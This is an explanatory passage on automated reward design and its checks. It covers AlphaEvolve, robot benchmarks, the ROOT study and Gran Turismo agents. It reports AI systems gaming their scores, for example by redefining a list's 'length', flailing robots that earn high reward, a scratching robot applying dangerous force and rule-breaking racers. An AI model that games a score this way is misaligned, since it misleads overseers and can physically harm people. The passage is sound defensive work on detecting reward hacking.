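Users of AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model rewrites programs to raise a score, often run into this problem. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), one user reports that the system defined a new kind of list and changed what its "length" meant.

The same thing happens with rewards written by language models. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares Eureka, five similar methods and two new ones on robot benchmarks. Of 67 policies for a simulated humanoid walking or crawling, nine got more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward. Two of the paper's authors watched videos of the policies and judged all nine unnatural, with the robot flailing its limbs.

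The researchers wrote two simple control programs by hand to test whether the learning process had caused the problem. One made the robot hop while facing backwards, and the other made it rock in place. Both scored about as well as the trained policies, so the problem was in the benchmark's reward.

A designer who only wants speed may not mind an odd gait, but anyone would object to the behavior in another of the paper's examples. A robot trained to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. It did poorly on a separate measure of the patient's preferences.

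How far a score can be trusted depends on the task. The raters' judgements of whether the robot had done its task correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 for simple manipulation, 0.36 for assisting patients and 0.26 for the humanoid. Part of the mismatch may come from the ratings, since there were only two raters and some outcomes are hard to see on video.

*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) scored six language-model methods on how accurately the robot moved its legs and on a video model's rating of how well the behaviour matched the request. For a four-legged robot that was supposed to crawl sideways like a crab, Text2Reward had the highest accuracy, 65%, but a video rating of only 2.72 out of 5. ROOT, the paper's own method, had an accuracy of 48% and a rating of 4.44. The rating may favour ROOT, which uses a video model's feedback during its search. People comparing pairs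 of videos preferred ROOT by a smaller margin, in 51% to 63% of cases.

Both robot studies compare finished policies. They show that a policy can score high and still behave badly, but not that more searching made the behaviour worse.

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a controlled test. Its system writes rewards for a racing game from the instruction to win while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, a vision-language model picks the best of five trained agents, then either a person or a language model comments on the winner, depending on the version of the system.

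The researchers ran each version ten times and measured how long the final agents spent touching other cars or off the track. All ten agents from the version with human comments stayed within the limits, compared with three of the ten from the automatic version. A difference this large would arise by chance about three times in 1,000. The best agent from the automatic version was about as fast as GT Sophy, a champion-level agent with an expert-designed reward, so a designer who looked only at speed would have missed the problem.

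The vision-language model's judgments matched people's on 74% of pairs, close to the 79% on which people agreed with each other. But those pairs came from the version with human comments, and the model may be less reliable at judging the agents that an unsupervised search produces.

### Checks a designer can run

No single check covers both a reward that doesn't transfer and a score that measures the wrong thing.

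| Check | Can it expose a reward that fits only one learner, budget or environment? | Can it expose a flawed outer score? |
|---|---|---|
| Train new runs and other learners | Yes | Rarely |
| Train longer | Yes | Sometimes |
| Remove the extra reward late in training | Sometimes | No |
| Hold out a second measure | Sometimes | Yes |
| Inspect the optimal policy in a small version | Yes, for other layouts | Yes, if a person looks at the behaviour |

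The natural first test of an optimized reward is to use it in new runs with the same learner. Metoyer's three best candidates from CMA-ES averaged 0.69 during the search but 0.56 on new runs, while the three best from random search improved on new runs and scored higher than the CMA-ES candidates. Testing a reward with other learners is worthwhile only if the designer expects to use them. The results of Booth and colleagues are a good reason to run that test, although some rewards pass it. For example, lifetime-trained rewards passed when Zheng and colleagues gave them to Q-learning agents.

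Training longer shows whether agents find a loophole or settle on a suboptimal strategy. The clearest evidence is still Sorg's fishing grid, where the best reward for a short lifetime kept the agent eating worms in a longer one. The Gran Turismo searches compared agents after 300 epochs of training, but the final agents trained for 1,500, so a designer would need to check the longer runs as well. A training reward that keeps rising while the task score falls is a warning sign.

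The case for removing the extra reward rests mostly on reasoning. An agent that already reaches the goal regularly also receives the task reward regularly, so it can continue training on that reward alone. If its score then rises, the extra reward was holding it back. However, an agent stuck at a nearby, inferior goal may stay there, and useful habits that the task reward doesn't support can fade. MIRA and LaGEA fade out their hints, but as part of a larger method, so their results don't isolate the effect of this step. Removing the extra reward also can't repair a flawed task reward, because the agent then trains only on the flawed reward.

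Checking a second measure is the best-supported safeguard. Measuring contact force revealed that the scratching robot was dangerous, and measuring collision times revealed the problem with the racing agents. The designer should measure such quantities directly where possible, since *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a vision-language model that rated videos in which the camera angle hid the outcome. The designer can also test the score before training by applying it to a few deliberately silly policies, such as the backward hopper.

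Once the search uses the second measure to choose rewards, that measure becomes part of the outer score, and the designer needs another one as a check. Using it in the search may still be worthwhile. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* recommends auditing for exploits inside the search loop, and Metoyer advises including the exploits a designer can foresee in the environments used for selection. But designers can't foresee every exploit. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that AlphaEvolve's users had a language model look for common loopholes before each search. It caught many, but new ones still often appeared.

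Solving a small version of the task exactly takes little computation, and doing so showed that 16 of the 30 rewards submitted by experts were invalid. The designer should try several layouts, since 11 of those 16 rewards passed in the easier ones. Comparing the resulting policy with the optimal policy for the task reward can reveal errors only in the training reward. To find an error in the task reward, someone has to watch what its optimal policy does.

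Agents also may not learn the policy that is optimal under a reward. In an earlier study that Metoyer describes, solving the task was optimal under a hand-designed reward, yet agents with a reset action learned to use it and stopped solving the task. A designer should therefore train agents in the small version too.
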